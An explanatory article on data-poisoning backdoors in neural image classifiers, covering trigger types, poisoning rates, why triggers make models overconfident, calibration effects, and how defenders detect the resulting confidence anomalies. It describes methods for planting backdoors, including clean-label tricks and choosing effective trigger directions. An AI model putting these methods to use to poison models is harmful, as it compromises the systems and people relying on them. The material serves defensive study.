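# Confidence and calibration distortions in backdoored neural classifiers

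## What are backdoors, confidence and calibration?

A neural classifier sorts inputs, such as photographs or sentences, into a fixed set of classes, using numerical weights learned from labelled examples. A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a trained classifier assign any input carrying a particular mark, called the trigger, to a class the attacker chose in advance, called the target class. The classifier treats inputs without the trigger, called clean inputs, as usual, so testing it on ordinary data doesn't reveal the backdoor. A classifier also gives a probability for each answer, and backdoored classifiers are often far more confident about triggered inputs than about clean ones. Defenders have built detectors that use this excess confidence, and attackers have looked for ways to remove it.

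### How poisoning plants a backdoor

The usual method is data poisoning, in which the attacker slips altered samples into the training data. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, give a small example with MNIST, a standard collection of greyscale images of handwritten digits. They took 600 of 50,000 training images, put a small square in the bottom-right corner of each, and changed every label to 7. Then they trained a network in the ordinary way on altered and unaltered images together. The square always goes with the label 7, so a network that fits its training data acquires a rule linking the two. The finished model classified 98.86% of clean digits correctly and read 99.86% of the digits bearing the square as 7, whatever digit was really there. (The true class of an input before the attacker adds the trigger is its source class.)

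The poisoning rate is the share of training samples that the attacker has altered, here 1.2%. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) surveyed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that rates of 1% and 5% were the most common. Attacks can succeed at much lower rates. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) added about 50 images to a face-recognition training set of around 600,000 (under 0.01%), and the model then classified more than 90% of triggered faces as the target person.

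That 90% is an attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs from other classes that the model assigns to the target class. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Tsipras, Turner and Mądry, 2019) includes the restriction to other classes in its formal definition. A network would classify a genuine 7 with a square in the corner as a 7 whether or not it had a backdoor. On a test set with equal numbers of all ten digits, counting such images would give a network without a backdoor a success rate of about 10%.

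Clean accuracy is the share of clean test inputs that the model classifies correctly, and the attacker wants the backdoor to leave it unchanged. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which introduced these attacks, tested all 90 pairings of a source digit with a different target digit, using a single bright pixel as the trigger. Error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and the model failed to assign the target class to at most 0.09% of triggered images. A buyer's validation set holds only clean images, so checking accuracy on it will not reveal a backdoor like this.

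A person leafing through the poisoned digits would, however, notice an 8 marked as a 7. Attacks that relabel in this way go by the name of dirty-label or corrupted-label attacks. A clean-label attack alters only images that already belong to the target class and leaves their labels alone. Just stamping the trigger on correctly labelled images works badly: when Tsipras and colleagues tried it, even 25% poisoning took the success rate above 50% for only one class. The network could recognise the images from their ordinary content and had little reason to rely on the trigger. They therefore distorted the images slightly beforehand, which made the content harder to learn from and left the trigger as the easier cue. *Narcissus* (2022) later needed altered images amounting to just 0.5% of the target class, or 0.05% of the whole training set. (The two percentages describe the same images, so it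 is worth checking which one a paper quotes.)

Triggers come in several forms. The formulas below follow *MM-BD* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2022). In them, x is the original image, u is the attacker's pattern, m is a mask that equals 1 where the pattern goes and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication.

- A patch trigger overwrites a small region of the image: x̃ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ u.
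- A blended trigger mixes the pattern in at a low opacity α, so that the image still shows through: x̃ = (1 − αm) ⊙ x + αm ⊙ u.
- A warped trigger adds no content and bends the existing image slightly along a fixed, smooth field of displacements, the method of Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*.
- A sample-specific trigger differs from image to image; Li, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers*, produce one with a network that hides a short string in each image as faint noise.

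These categories overlap. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) classifies the warped trigger as sample-specific, presumably because a single displacement field changes each image's pixels differently. Attackers also differ in how much they control. Some can only add samples to a data set that someone else will train on, while others run the training themselves, as Nguyen and Tran assume, and can change the procedure as well as the data.

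### From logits to confidence

Gu and colleagues also tested their attack on a real stop sign near their office. They stuck a yellow Post-it note on the sign and photographed it, and their backdoored network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. Chen and colleagues' definition of a successful attack includes an optional requirement that the network's confidence exceed some threshold.

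A figure like that 95% comes from a short calculation. The last layer of the network gives each class k a score z_k, called a logit, which can be any real number. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The results are all positive and add up to 1. The class with the largest probability is the prediction, and that probability is the confidence. The margin of a class is its logit minus the largest logit among the other classes, so the predicted class has a positive margin unless there is a tie.

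Training adjusts the weights to reduce the average cross-entropy loss. The loss for each sample is −ln p_y, where p_y is the probability the model assigns to the sample's label y in the data set (for a relabelled sample, the attacker's label). The loss approaches zero as p_y approaches 1 but never reaches it, so widening the margin still lowers the loss slightly even when the prediction is already correct.

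Prediction entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are. In bits, it is −Σ_k p_k log₂ p_k. It is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally probable, at about 3.32 bits for ten classes. Unlike confidence, entropy also depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the other classes. With ten classes and a confidence of 0.7, the entropy is about 0.88 bits if a single rival class has the remaining 0.3, and about 1.83 bits if the other nine share it equally.

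With only two classes, everything depends on the margin M of the predicted class, and the confidence is 1 / (1 + exp(−M)):

| Margin | Confidence | Entropy (bits) | Loss if the prediction matches the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.127 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.13 | 0.018 |
| 8 | 0.9997 | 0.004 | 0.0003 |

With two classes, increasing the margin from 2 to 4 adds about 0.10 to the confidence, while increasing it from 4 to 8 adds less than 0.02. This flattening, called saturation, makes large margins hard to distinguish by confidence. Margins of 8 and 80 both give 1.00 to two decimals. Wang and colleagues look for backdoors in the logits, where these margins are still far apart. With more than two classes, the same margin can give a range of confidences. For ten classes, a margin of 4 can give anything from about 0.86, when the nine losing classes tie, to just under 0.982, when all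 but one of them are negligible.

### Calibration

Calibration is the agreement between a model's confidence and how often it is correct. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of 100 predictions, each with a confidence of 0.8, of which 80 should be correct.

Nobody can check this for every possible value of confidence with a finite test set, so the standard practice is to sort predictions into bins of similar confidence. A reliability diagram plots the accuracy in each bin against the confidence. A perfectly calibrated model gives points on the diagonal; a point below it marks overconfidence, and a point above it underconfidence. The expected calibration error (ECE) boils the diagram down to one number, the average distance between accuracy and mean confidence, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin:

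ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where n_b is the number of predictions in bin b and n the total.

Suppose a model makes 1,000 predictions that fall into two bins. The first bin contains 800 predictions, with a mean confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.92. The second contains 200, with a mean confidence of 0.70 and an accuracy of 0.72. The ECE is 0.8 × 0.03 + 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.028. The model is overconfident in the first bin and underconfident in the second, but these errors do not cancel because the formula takes absolute values. The gap between overall confidence (0.90) and overall accuracy (0.88) is only 0.02.

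ECE has known weaknesses. It depends on the choice of bins and measures only the calibration of the predicted class. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) therefore repeated its measurements with the cross-entropy loss on test data and with the Brier score, a squared-error measure of probabilities, to make sure that its findings did not depend on ECE. A classifier can also have a low ECE and still be inaccurate. For example, a model that ignores its input and assigns a probability of 0.1 to each of ten equally common classes has an ECE of zero and an accuracy of 10%.

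Calibration can also worsen while accuracy stays the same. In *Calibration Attacks*, Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024) made tiny changes to test inputs that raised or lowered confidence without changing any predicted class, and this made calibration much worse. In the worst case, each wrong answer has a confidence of 1 and each right answer has the lowest confidence a predicted class can have, which is 1/K for K classes. The ECE is then 1 − q/K, where q is the accuracy. For a ten-class model that is right 90% of the time, the ECE is 0.91.

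Temperature scaling, the simplest common repair, divides all of a trained network's logits by a single positive number T, the temperature, before applying softmax. T is the value that minimises the cross-entropy loss on held-out data. A T above 1 moves the probabilities closer together. With T = 2, for example, a margin of 4 between two classes becomes a margin of 2, and in a two-class problem the confidence falls from 0.982 to 0.88. The order of the classes doesn't change, so accuracy stays the same. In 2017 Guo and colleagues used temperature scaling to cut the ECE of a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small colour images in 100 classes, from 16.53% to 1.26%.

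According to the literature review in *VOLTA* (2026), a 2019 evaluation found that recalibrated models, including temperature-scaled ones, were less well calibrated than reported, and by 2021 newer designs such as Vision Transformers combined high accuracy with good calibration. Reliability diagrams, ECE and temperature scaling are still in common use. In a backdoored model, temperature scaling cannot change the relative margins of triggered and clean inputs. It divides all logits by T, which shrinks every margin in the same proportion, so a triggered input whose margin was twice that of a clean input still has twice the margin afterwards.

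### Certainty, miscalibration and stability

People easily run these ideas together, and a good deal of confusion about backdoor detection comes from doing so.

Miscalibration is a property of a population of inputs, so high confidence on a single input, such as 0.9997 on a clearly written 3, is not in itself a fault. Whether a model is miscalibrated depends on which inputs are included and which labels count as correct. Suppose the model gives a confidence of 0.999 to digits with the square in the corner. If the true digits count as correct and genuine 7s are excluded, almost all the predictions are wrong, and the gap between confidence and accuracy is close to 1. If the attacker's label counts as correct, 99.86% of the predictions are right and the calibration is nearly perfect. A clean test set contains none of these images, so its ECE can be low even when the model is badly miscalibrated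 on them. Even if 1% of inputs carried the trigger, the ECE of the mixture could exceed that of the clean inputs by at most 0.01.

A perturbation test measures a prediction's stability by altering the input or the model and recording how much the prediction changes. When Gao and colleagues blended a clean 8 with images of other digits, the predicted class varied from blend to blend. When they did the same to an 8 with the square in its corner, the network predicted 7 every time. Confidence on the original image does not determine stability. A network may be almost certain about a clean 8 and still change its answer when the image is blended with another digit, while a prediction with a confidence of only 0.6 may stay the same in every blend.

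### How to score a detector

A detector that inspects inputs usually gives each one a score and flags those beyond a threshold. The false rejection rate is the share of clean inputs it wrongly flags, and the false acceptance rate is the share of triggered inputs it lets through. Moving the threshold lowers one rate and raises the other. Many papers report the true positive rate, which is 1 minus the false acceptance rate when "positive" means triggered. Detectors that inspect whole models use the same kinds of rates, counted over models.

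Triggered inputs may be rare, in which case most of a detector's alarms can be false even at a false rejection rate of 1%. If 10,000 clean inputs and 10 triggered ones arrive, a detector with that rate and no misses raises about 110 alarms, of which about 100 are false.

Researchers use the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) to compare detectors without choosing a threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen triggered input gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen clean one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A detector with a high AUROC can still perform poorly at the threshold used in practice. For example, if the scores of clean and triggered inputs follow normal distributions with equal variance, a detector with an AUROC of 0.95 misses about half of the triggered inputs at a false rejection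 rate of 1%.

### Who the defender is

Which of these quantities a defender can measure depends on what they can access, and surveys classify defences in a similar way. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) separates defences that inspect the training set, the trained model or the incoming inputs. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) distinguishes access to training data from access to a deployed model alone.

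A company that trains its own model on data from elsewhere has the training set, so it can track each sample's loss during training, remove samples and retrain. About a third of the defences surveyed by Abad and colleagues act during training.

A defender who downloads a trained model has its weights but not its training data. The defender can compute logits for any input and search for inputs that produce extreme logits. Nearly 60% of the surveyed defences work on trained models. Most of these also need a small set of clean samples, which Abad and colleagues treat as a standard assumption, but the detector of Wang and colleagues doesn't need them.

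The customer of an online service can only send queries. In *ArcGen* (2025), for instance, the defender supplies inputs and sees the probability of each class, and knows roughly what kind of data the model learned from but has none of the training samples. If the service returns the probabilities in full precision, the customer can still compute the margin, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the largest probability to the second largest. If the service rounds them to two decimals, most of the information about very certain predictions is lost. If it returns only the predicted class, the customer cannot obtain the confidence but can still perturb an input and see whether the prediction changes.

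Attackers may know which test their model will have to pass. An attack designed with that knowledge is called an adaptive attack. Such attacks had been considered for only about 58% of the defences that Abad and colleagues surveyed.

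## Why does a trigger make a classifier nearly certain?

The usual explanation is repetition. Wang and colleagues, in *MM-BD*, point out that an attacker puts the same pattern into every poisoned sample, whereas the natural features of a class vary. Pictures in a "bird" class, for example, show several species from different angles and in different light, and no single cue appears in all of them. Because the same trigger always comes with the target label, a network can learn it from few examples, and training keeps strengthening the link between trigger and label well after the predictions are right. Wang and colleagues call this overfitting and say it raises the target class's logit and lowers the logits of all the other classes.

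Both effects follow from the cross-entropy loss. Its derivative with respect to a logit z_k is p_k − 1 for the labelled class and p_k for every other class, where p_k is the predicted probability of class k. A training step on a poisoned sample therefore raises the target logit in proportion to 1 − p_t and lowers each other logit in proportion to that class's probability. In a simplified model whose logits are linear in the pixels, the step adds a small multiple of the poisoned image, including both source content and trigger, to the target class's weights. Training on clean images with similar content counteracts the source content's contribution, because those images carry the source label. It doesn't counteract the trigger's contribution, because no clean image contains the trigger.

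The loss keeps pushing the target logit further above the others, though less strongly as the margin grows. *CUBA* (2025), which proposes an attack that limits the size of the logits, also attributes overconfident predictions to minimising cross-entropy on triggered images, which keeps raising the target logit.

### Boosting and suppression in trained networks

Wang and colleagues illustrated the argument with two-dimensional inputs, so that the margin could be plotted at every possible input. They drew 500 training samples for each of three classes, using many Gaussian clusters per class to imitate natural variety. They then added either 10 or 100 poisoned samples with class 3 as the target (0.7% or 6.3% of the resulting training set). A network with three hidden layers reached nearly 91% clean accuracy in both cases, with an attack success rate of 92% for 10 poisoned samples and 99% for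 100. In both cases, the margin of class 3 peaked well above those of the other two classes, and the peak stood out more with 100 poisoned samples. Each peak is the largest margin anywhere in the plane, not necessarily the margin at a triggered sample.

The suppression is easier to see in two image classifiers that the researchers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes. One was clean, and the other had a backdoor with a single brightened pixel as the trigger and "deer" as the target class. The researchers searched for inputs that maximised the deer logit and left the other nine logits free. Those nine came out much lower in the backdoored classifier than in the clean one.

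There is a duller explanation, which is that poisoning makes the target class bigger and classifiers favour common classes. Wang and colleagues did find that a clean model can acquire an abnormally large margin for one class if that class heavily outnumbers the rest. But they also built a poisoned training set with exactly 4,000 samples per class, and the target class still stood out, with a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ in their outlier test. (The test compares the largest margin with a curve fitted to the margins of the other classes, of which CIFAR-10 supplies only nine, so the exact figure means little.)

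### What a linear model guarantees

The same researchers give a short derivation for a linear classifier, in which the logit of class c is w_c · x, the dot product of the class's weight vector and the image. Suppose training fits every sample, clean or poisoned, with a margin of at least τ. The attacker copies a clean training image x_s from the source class s, adds the trigger v to the copy, and labels it as the target class t.

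- The poisoned copy has the label t, so (w_t − w_s) · (x_s + v) ≥ τ.
- The clean original has the label s, so (w_s − w_t) · x_s ≥ τ.
- Adding the two inequalities cancels x_s and leaves (w_t − w_s) · v ≥ 2τ.

In words, the content of the image pulls towards the source class by at least τ. The trigger has to cancel that pull and then supply a margin of τ in the other direction. On its own it therefore contributes at least 2τ towards the target class, measured against the source class. (If the attacker overwrites the original instead of adding a copy, the second inequality has to hold for an image that the model never saw.)

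A triggered source image contains both the trigger and source-class content that works against it, and the assumption guarantees the two together a margin of only τ, the same as for any clean training image. The full 2τ would be guaranteed only for an input that contained the trigger and nothing favouring the source class. Wang and colleagues use the result to argue that the target class should have the largest maximum margin, but strictly it only raises the lower bound on that class's maximum margin, and another class could exceed its own bound by enough to have a larger one.

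The guarantee is stronger for images that the attacker has no need to attack. A clean training image x_t from the target class satisfies (w_t − w_s) · x_t ≥ τ. Adding the trigger's contribution gives

(w_t − w_s) · (x_t + v) ≥ τ + 2τ = 3τ.

When a target-class image carries the trigger, its content and the trigger both favor the target class. If the attacker poisoned images from every other class, the margin over all of them is at least 3τ. If the poisoned images all came from s, the bound holds only against s. With two classes and τ = 4, the model's confidence is at least 0.982 on a triggered source image from the training set and at least 0.99999 on a target-class image with the trigger. The attack success rate excludes target-class images, so measuring confidence on the same triggered images leaves out those on which the linear model is most confident.

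The attacker adds the same trigger to every source image, so it has to be strong enough for the one that is hardest to override. Suppose there are two classes, τ = 4, and three source images have margins of 4, 5 and 12 before the trigger is added. The trigger must contribute at least 16, which gives the triggered copies margins of at least 12, 11 and 4. Their average is at least 9, against 7 for the originals. If the original margins had been 4, 7 and 10, a contribution of 14 would have been enough, and both averages could have been 7. A few source images that are unusually hard to override can therefore make the trigger stronger than the others need, but the linear model doesn't require triggered images to be classified more confidently than clean ones.

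The swing of 2τ carries over to a real network because it doesn't depend on linearity. If a network assigns the clean image to s with a margin of τ and the triggered copy to t with a margin of τ, the difference between those two logits has moved by at least 2τ, whatever happened in the layers between. The 3τ result also requires the trigger to move other images by about the same amount. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) gives some reason to expect this. According to the paper, the trigger shifts the network's internal representations of images along a roughly common direction, which raises the component that favours the target class. The last layer of a typical classifier is linear in that representation, so a common shift there has the same role as v. Wang and colleagues similarly argue that triggers whose pixels differ from image to image resemble one another deeper in the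 network, so the repetition remains.

### Measured confidence on poisoned samples

Lower bounds do not show how confident trained networks actually are. In *Confidence Matters*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2022) trained a fairly small network (six convolutional layers and two dense ones) on CIFAR-10, using the BadNets attack with a 4 × 4 square in the corner as the trigger. They varied the poisoning rate and recorded mean confidence on the poisoned training samples and on the clean training samples of the target class. When the attack success rate reached 85%, mean confidence was 0.95 on the poisoned samples and 0.92 on the clean ones. Confidence on the clean samples stayed fairly stable as the poisoning rate rose, so the gap comes from the poisoned samples.

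A gap of 0.03 is smaller than "near certainty" suggests, but it was measured on a backdoor that still failed on 15% of triggered test inputs. In a second experiment, the researchers tested stronger backdoors. They raised the poisoning rate in steps of 0.1 percentage points until the attack success rate passed 95%, then compared the full distributions of confidence. Most poisoned samples now had clearly higher confidence than the clean ones. This held for five different attacks and for three more complicated versions of BadNets, one of which planted three triggers with three different target classes. All these confidence figures describe samples the network had trained on, and confidence on new triggered images could be lower.

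Wang, Yao and colleagues also offer a theorem that links confidence to attack success. Let R(g) be the expected loss of a classifier g on clean data. Let g* be the best classifier for the clean data and g_a the best one for the poisoned data. With high probability,

R(g_a) − R(g*) ≤ C + 2 Σ_z a_z Σ_i |ℓ(g*(x_i), z) − ℓ(g_a(x_i), t)|

where C collects terms for the flexibility of the model and the size of the training set, a_z is the share of class z that the attacker poisons, and the inner sum runs over the poisoned samples from that class. Each absolute value compares two losses on one sample: the clean model's loss with the true label z, and the poisoned model's loss with the target label t. The researchers reason that if the attacker poisons few samples, and the model is about as confident in them after poisoning as before, the right-hand side is small and a highly effective attack is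 unlikely.

This argument is weaker than it looks. The proof assumes a bounded loss, but cross-entropy is unbounded unless the probabilities are kept away from zero. It also assumes that poisoning leaves predictions on clean data unchanged and that the trigger is small enough to ignore. The last two assumptions are hard to reconcile, because without the trigger a poisoned image is indistinguishable from a clean image of the source class. The left-hand side of the inequality measures extra loss on clean data, and the step from there to attack success is informal. The inequality is also only an upper bound, so a large right-hand side doesn't imply a large left-hand side. Because the sum uses absolute values, a fall in confidence after poisoning would enlarge it as much as an equal rise. The claim that effective attacks come with high confidence therefore rests on the measurements, which also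 motivate DTInspector, the detector introduced in the same paper.

### How strong a trigger has to be

Repetition explains why the network picks up the trigger, but not how much repetition it needs. In September 2026 Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, worked this out exactly for a very small model, a single "quadratic neuron":

f(x) = w · x + (β/2)(u · x)² + c

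The sign of f gives the predicted class. The linear part of f is a weighted sum of the input's coordinates, and the quadratic part is β/2 times the square of the input's component along one direction u, where β is the curvature. Clean inputs come from two equally common Gaussian classes with opposite means and the labels +1 and −1. The attacker takes a fraction π of the +1 class, shifts each of those samples by αv (a trigger of strength α in the direction v) and changes its label to −1, so π/2 of all samples are poisoned. Training minimises the squared difference between f and the label, which gives an explicit formula for the best weights.

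In a model that cannot learn new features (β = 0), the poisoned samples tilt w against the trigger direction by an amount proportional to πα. At test time, the trigger shifts an input by α along that direction, so the score changes in proportion to πα². To keep this change constant as π shrinks, the attacker has to increase α in proportion to π^(−1/2).

With feature learning, the direction u turns towards the trigger. The poisoned samples then give β a value proportional to −πα², where a clean model would have β = 0, so poisoning creates a trigger detector. On a triggered input, (u · x)² is roughly proportional to α², so the detector's contribution to the score is proportional to πα⁴. The required trigger strength therefore grows only as π^(−1/4). An attacker with a hundredth as many poisoned samples needs a trigger ten times as strong against the linear model, but only about 3.2 times as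 strong against the model that learns features. Clean accuracy does not change to first order in π in either model.

Seddik and Seddik assumed, rather than derived, that u is in the best position for detecting the trigger. When they trained all the parameters together by gradient descent, u kept between 64% and 95% of the maximum overlap with the trigger, which is close enough for the detector to dominate. Simulations on data modelled on four sources, one synthetic and three built from image collections, gave exponents of about −1/2 and −1/4, as predicted. For handwritten 3s and 8s, with π = 0.01 and α = 1, the attack success rate was 97% with the quadratic part and 15% without it. These simulations drew their training samples from Gaussian clouds matched to the images, not from the images themselves. Consistent with these results, a neural network in a separate experiment needed a weaker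 trigger at every poisoning fraction when it could learn features than when its features were frozen.

The fourth power shows how easily an attacker can move inputs across the decision boundary. It does not by itself prove that softmax saturates, because the model has no softmax and uses squared loss instead of cross-entropy. Squared loss penalises overshooting. For the label −1, a score of −3 incurs the same loss as a score of +1. As the trigger gets very strong, β shrinks again and the average score of triggered inputs settles at the label, −1, whereas cross-entropy sets no such limit. The formulas still produce a mild confidence gap. If each class centre lies 1.5 standard deviations from the boundary and poisoning is rare, clean inputs of the target class have an average score of about −0.69, while the average for triggered inputs approaches −1 with the same spread. The attack success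 rate then reaches at most about 98.5%, compared with a clean accuracy of 93%.

A second theory, from Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026) in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, covers a loss closer to the usual one. They analyse linear classifiers trained with the logistic loss (cross-entropy for two classes) and a penalty on large weights. They vary the strength α of the trigger in the training data and keep the test-time trigger fixed. As α increases, the model's weight on the trigger direction rises to a peak, then decays at least as fast as log α / α. The weight falls because poisoned samples with a very strong trigger are so easy to classify that their loss barely affects the weights. Attack success rose and fell in the same way when they trained ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer network, on two CIFAR-10 classes with a 2 × 2 pixel trigger.

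Training with a stronger trigger may not make the classifier much more certain. At full training strength α, the trigger's contribution to the score is α times its weight, and for large α this product grows no faster than log α, so multiplying the strength by ten adds little. An attacker who trains with a strong trigger and later uses a weak one may do worse than one who uses a moderate trigger throughout.

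### When the overconfidence is weak

With few poisoned samples, a classifier has little repetition to learn from. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Wang, Yao and colleagues, attack success fell from 96% at a poisoning rate of 3% to 57% at 0.05% (25 of 50,000 images), and the gap in confidence appeared only as the rate rose. Wu and colleagues found that the loss on poisoned samples falls faster at higher poisoning rates and with stronger triggers. Classifiers usually learn triggers quickly, but small BadNets patches were an exception. Wu and colleagues suspect that augmentation, the routine random alteration of training images, damages such small patches.

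A faint trigger can succeed almost every time and still leave weaker signs of a backdoor in the network. One of the triggers in *MM-BD* is a chessboard pattern that brightens every other pixel by 3 steps on a scale of 255. On CIFAR-10 it reached an attack success rate of 99.9% with 2,000 poisoned images, while a 3 × 3 patch of noise needed only 500. The patch drove a subset of the network's neurons to unusually high activations. The chessboard raised activations only slightly above those of clean images, apparently because its effect was spread over many neurons. On CIFAR-100, the search for an abnormal margin identified the target class in 6 of 10 models with the chessboard and in all 10 with the patch.

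A trigger that looks faint to a person may still be strong for the model. *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (Wang, Kundu and colleagues, 2023) shows that an attack's success depends on the poisoning rate, the trigger's size and direction, and the distribution of the clean data. A trigger of a given size works best in the direction where clean data thin out fastest, and if the clean data lie within a subspace, an arbitrarily small trigger can be enough. Flynn and colleagues also find triggers most effective in directions where clean data vary least. (Seddik and Seddik's formula implies the same, although their comment on it states the reverse.) For a fixed direction, though, size matters a great deal. Where the fourth-power law holds, halving the trigger's strength cuts the detector's contribution to a sixteenth.

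The 2τ argument fails for clean-label attacks. A poisoned sample is x_t + v with its correct label t, and training requires only that (w_t − w_s) · (x_t + v) ≥ τ. If the content of x_t already supplies a margin of τ, the trigger can contribute nothing. This is why Turner, Tsipras and Mądry had to distort the images first in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*. When Wang, Xiang and colleagues tried this attack on CIFAR-10 at a poisoning rate of 0.4%, it succeeded on 11% of triggered images, and the target class had an abnormal margin in 1 model out of 10. At 25%, it succeeded on 94%, and all 10 models showed the anomaly. (The poisoning rates must be shares of the target class, which makes up only a tenth of the data.) Clean-label attacks that work well also fit the general pattern, since three of the five attacks for which Wang, Yao and colleagues found raised confidence were clean-label.

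There is less evidence on small networks. Wang, Kundu and colleagues cite a 2021 analysis by Manoj and Blum, who measured how much backdoor data a model can memorise and found that linear models with more parameters than they need are easier to attack. A network with little spare capacity should therefore have less room for a separate rule about the trigger. Manoj and Blum's result concerns whether a model learns the backdoor, so it bears on confidence only indirectly.

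Restricting the training reduces the margins more directly. Wang, Xiang and colleagues trained five backdoored CIFAR-10 models with differential privacy, a method that limits each sample's influence on the weights and adds noise. The margins of all ten classes shrank considerably, and clean accuracy dropped to 58%. The backdoor still worked on 88% of triggered images, and in all five models the target class's margin was still abnormally large compared with the others.

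## Does a backdoor change calibration on clean inputs?

In theory, a backdoor need not change calibration on clean inputs. A classifier that could perfectly distinguish triggered inputs from clean ones could learn the attacker's rule and keep its old probabilities for clean inputs. Trained networks don't distinguish them perfectly. Researchers routinely report these networks' accuracy on clean inputs but rarely their calibration, so the effect in practice is still largely unknown.

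### The best possible predictor

The Bayes-optimal predictor for a set of training data gives each label its true probability given the input, and no other predictor has a lower expected cross-entropy loss. Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, consider an attacker who contributes a single poisoned sample. They point out that the Bayes-optimal predictor for the poisoned data differs from the clean one only at that sample. The data are unchanged everywhere else, so the correct probabilities are too.

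Their bound for trained models follows from this. They measure error as the average discrepancy, on a scale from 0 to 1, between a model's output and the optimal clean predictor's, so it can cover confidence as well as labels. If one sample in n is poisoned, the error on clean data is at most 1/(1 − 1/n) times the error on the poisoned distribution, because clean inputs make up all but 1/n of that distribution. For k poisoned samples, the factor is 1/(1 − k/n), or about 1.05 at a poisoning rate of 5%. The bound is only useful if the model has learned the poisoned data well.

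Peinemann and colleagues prove a stronger result for linear models when the clean data never vary in some direction (a pixel that is always black, for example) and the attacker puts the trigger there. The trained weights then split into a part for the clean data and a part for the trigger. The trigger's part is multiplied by zero on a clean input, so it does not affect the prediction. They tested this by adding a dimension that was zero in every clean sample. The clean and poisoned models' predictions on 100 test samples were identical to two decimal places.

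Now take the opposite case, a trigger so faint that the network cannot detect it at all. The attacker relabels 5% of the cat pictures as "deer". For any cat picture, the best probability q for "cat" is the one that minimises

−0.95 ln q − 0.05 ln(1 − q)

and the minimum is at q = 0.95. The network still classifies every clean cat correctly, so its accuracy on cats is 100% and its confidence is 0.95, an underconfidence of 5 points. With ten equally common classes and the other nine perfectly calibrated, the ECE of the whole test set is only 0.005. (A large network might memorise the relabelled pictures instead, and then its confidence on new cats could be something else.) As a backdoor this is useless, of course, because the network classifies triggered cats as cats too.

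Real attacks lie somewhere between. The statistical model of Wang, Kundu and colleagues is a convenient way to see what happens there. Each training sample has a probability ρ of receiving the trigger and the target label, whatever its true class. Let p(x) be the true probability that a clean input x belongs to some class other than the target, and let r(x) be the density of triggered inputs at x divided by the density of clean inputs at x. Bayes' rule then gives the best probability for the poisoned data:

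p_poisoned(x) = p(x) / (1 + r(x) · ρ/(1 − ρ))

A perfectly recognisable trigger has r = 0 at every clean input, so the probabilities there don't change. An undetectable trigger has r = 1 everywhere, which with ρ = 0.05 gives 0.95 p(x), as for the cats. At r = 0.1, the loss is about half a point. But r can be well above 1 for a clean input that resembles a triggered one, such as a stop sign with an ordinary yellow sticky note on it. At r = 10, the input's probability falls to about 0.66 p(x). The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US research programme on backdoored models, calls trigger-free inputs whose outputs change "side-effect inputs".

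Such inputs must be rare, because r averages at most 1 over all clean inputs. Each further increase in r also has a smaller effect than the last, so the average loss of probability cannot exceed ρ. The undetectable trigger is therefore the worst case on average for the best possible predictor, but this isn't guaranteed to hold for a trained network.

Even when the trigger is perfectly recognisable, the attacker may change the proportions of the clean classes. Relabelling 5% of one class leaves 5% fewer clean images with that label, which multiplies the odds of that class against any other by 0.95. A probability of 0.5 for that class falls to 0.487, while one of 0.99 hardly changes. Truong, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers*, kept the number of images per label constant by replacing target-class images with poisoned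 ones. This removes clean images of the target class, so it lowers the odds of the target class instead.

### Why accuracy can hide a change

Accuracy depends only on which class the model ranks highest. If poisoning moves the difference between a perfectly calibrated two-class model's logits by 0.3 towards the target class on every clean input, the prediction changes only where the true probability of the source class lies between 0.5 and about 0.574. The two classes were almost equally likely on those inputs, so changing the predictions reduces accuracy only slightly.

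The confidences change much more widely. Inputs that belong to the source class 90% of the time now get a confidence of 0.87, and inputs that belong to the target class 90% of the time get 0.92. The model has become underconfident when it predicts the source class and overconfident when it predicts the target class.

The quadratic neuron of Seddik and Seddik, the small solvable model from the last section, behaves in much the same way. Poisoning a fraction π of the source class changes clean accuracy only in proportion to π², but it shifts the margins of the two clean classes by opposite amounts in proportion to π. If each class centre lies S standard deviations from the boundary and the trigger direction is unrelated to the difference between the classes, their equations imply a shift of π(1 + S²)/S standard deviations to first order. With S = 1.5 and π = 0.05, that is about 0.11. Accuracy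 on the source class drops from 93.3% to 91.8%, accuracy on the target class rises from 93.3% to 94.6%, and overall accuracy drops from 93.3% to 93.2%. Doubling π would double the shifts and roughly quadruple the drop in overall accuracy, which would still be under half a percentage point.

The neuron's scores are not probabilities, so this is not yet a result about calibration. But if the scores were converted to probabilities with a fixed formula, the source class's probabilities would be lower and the target class's higher.

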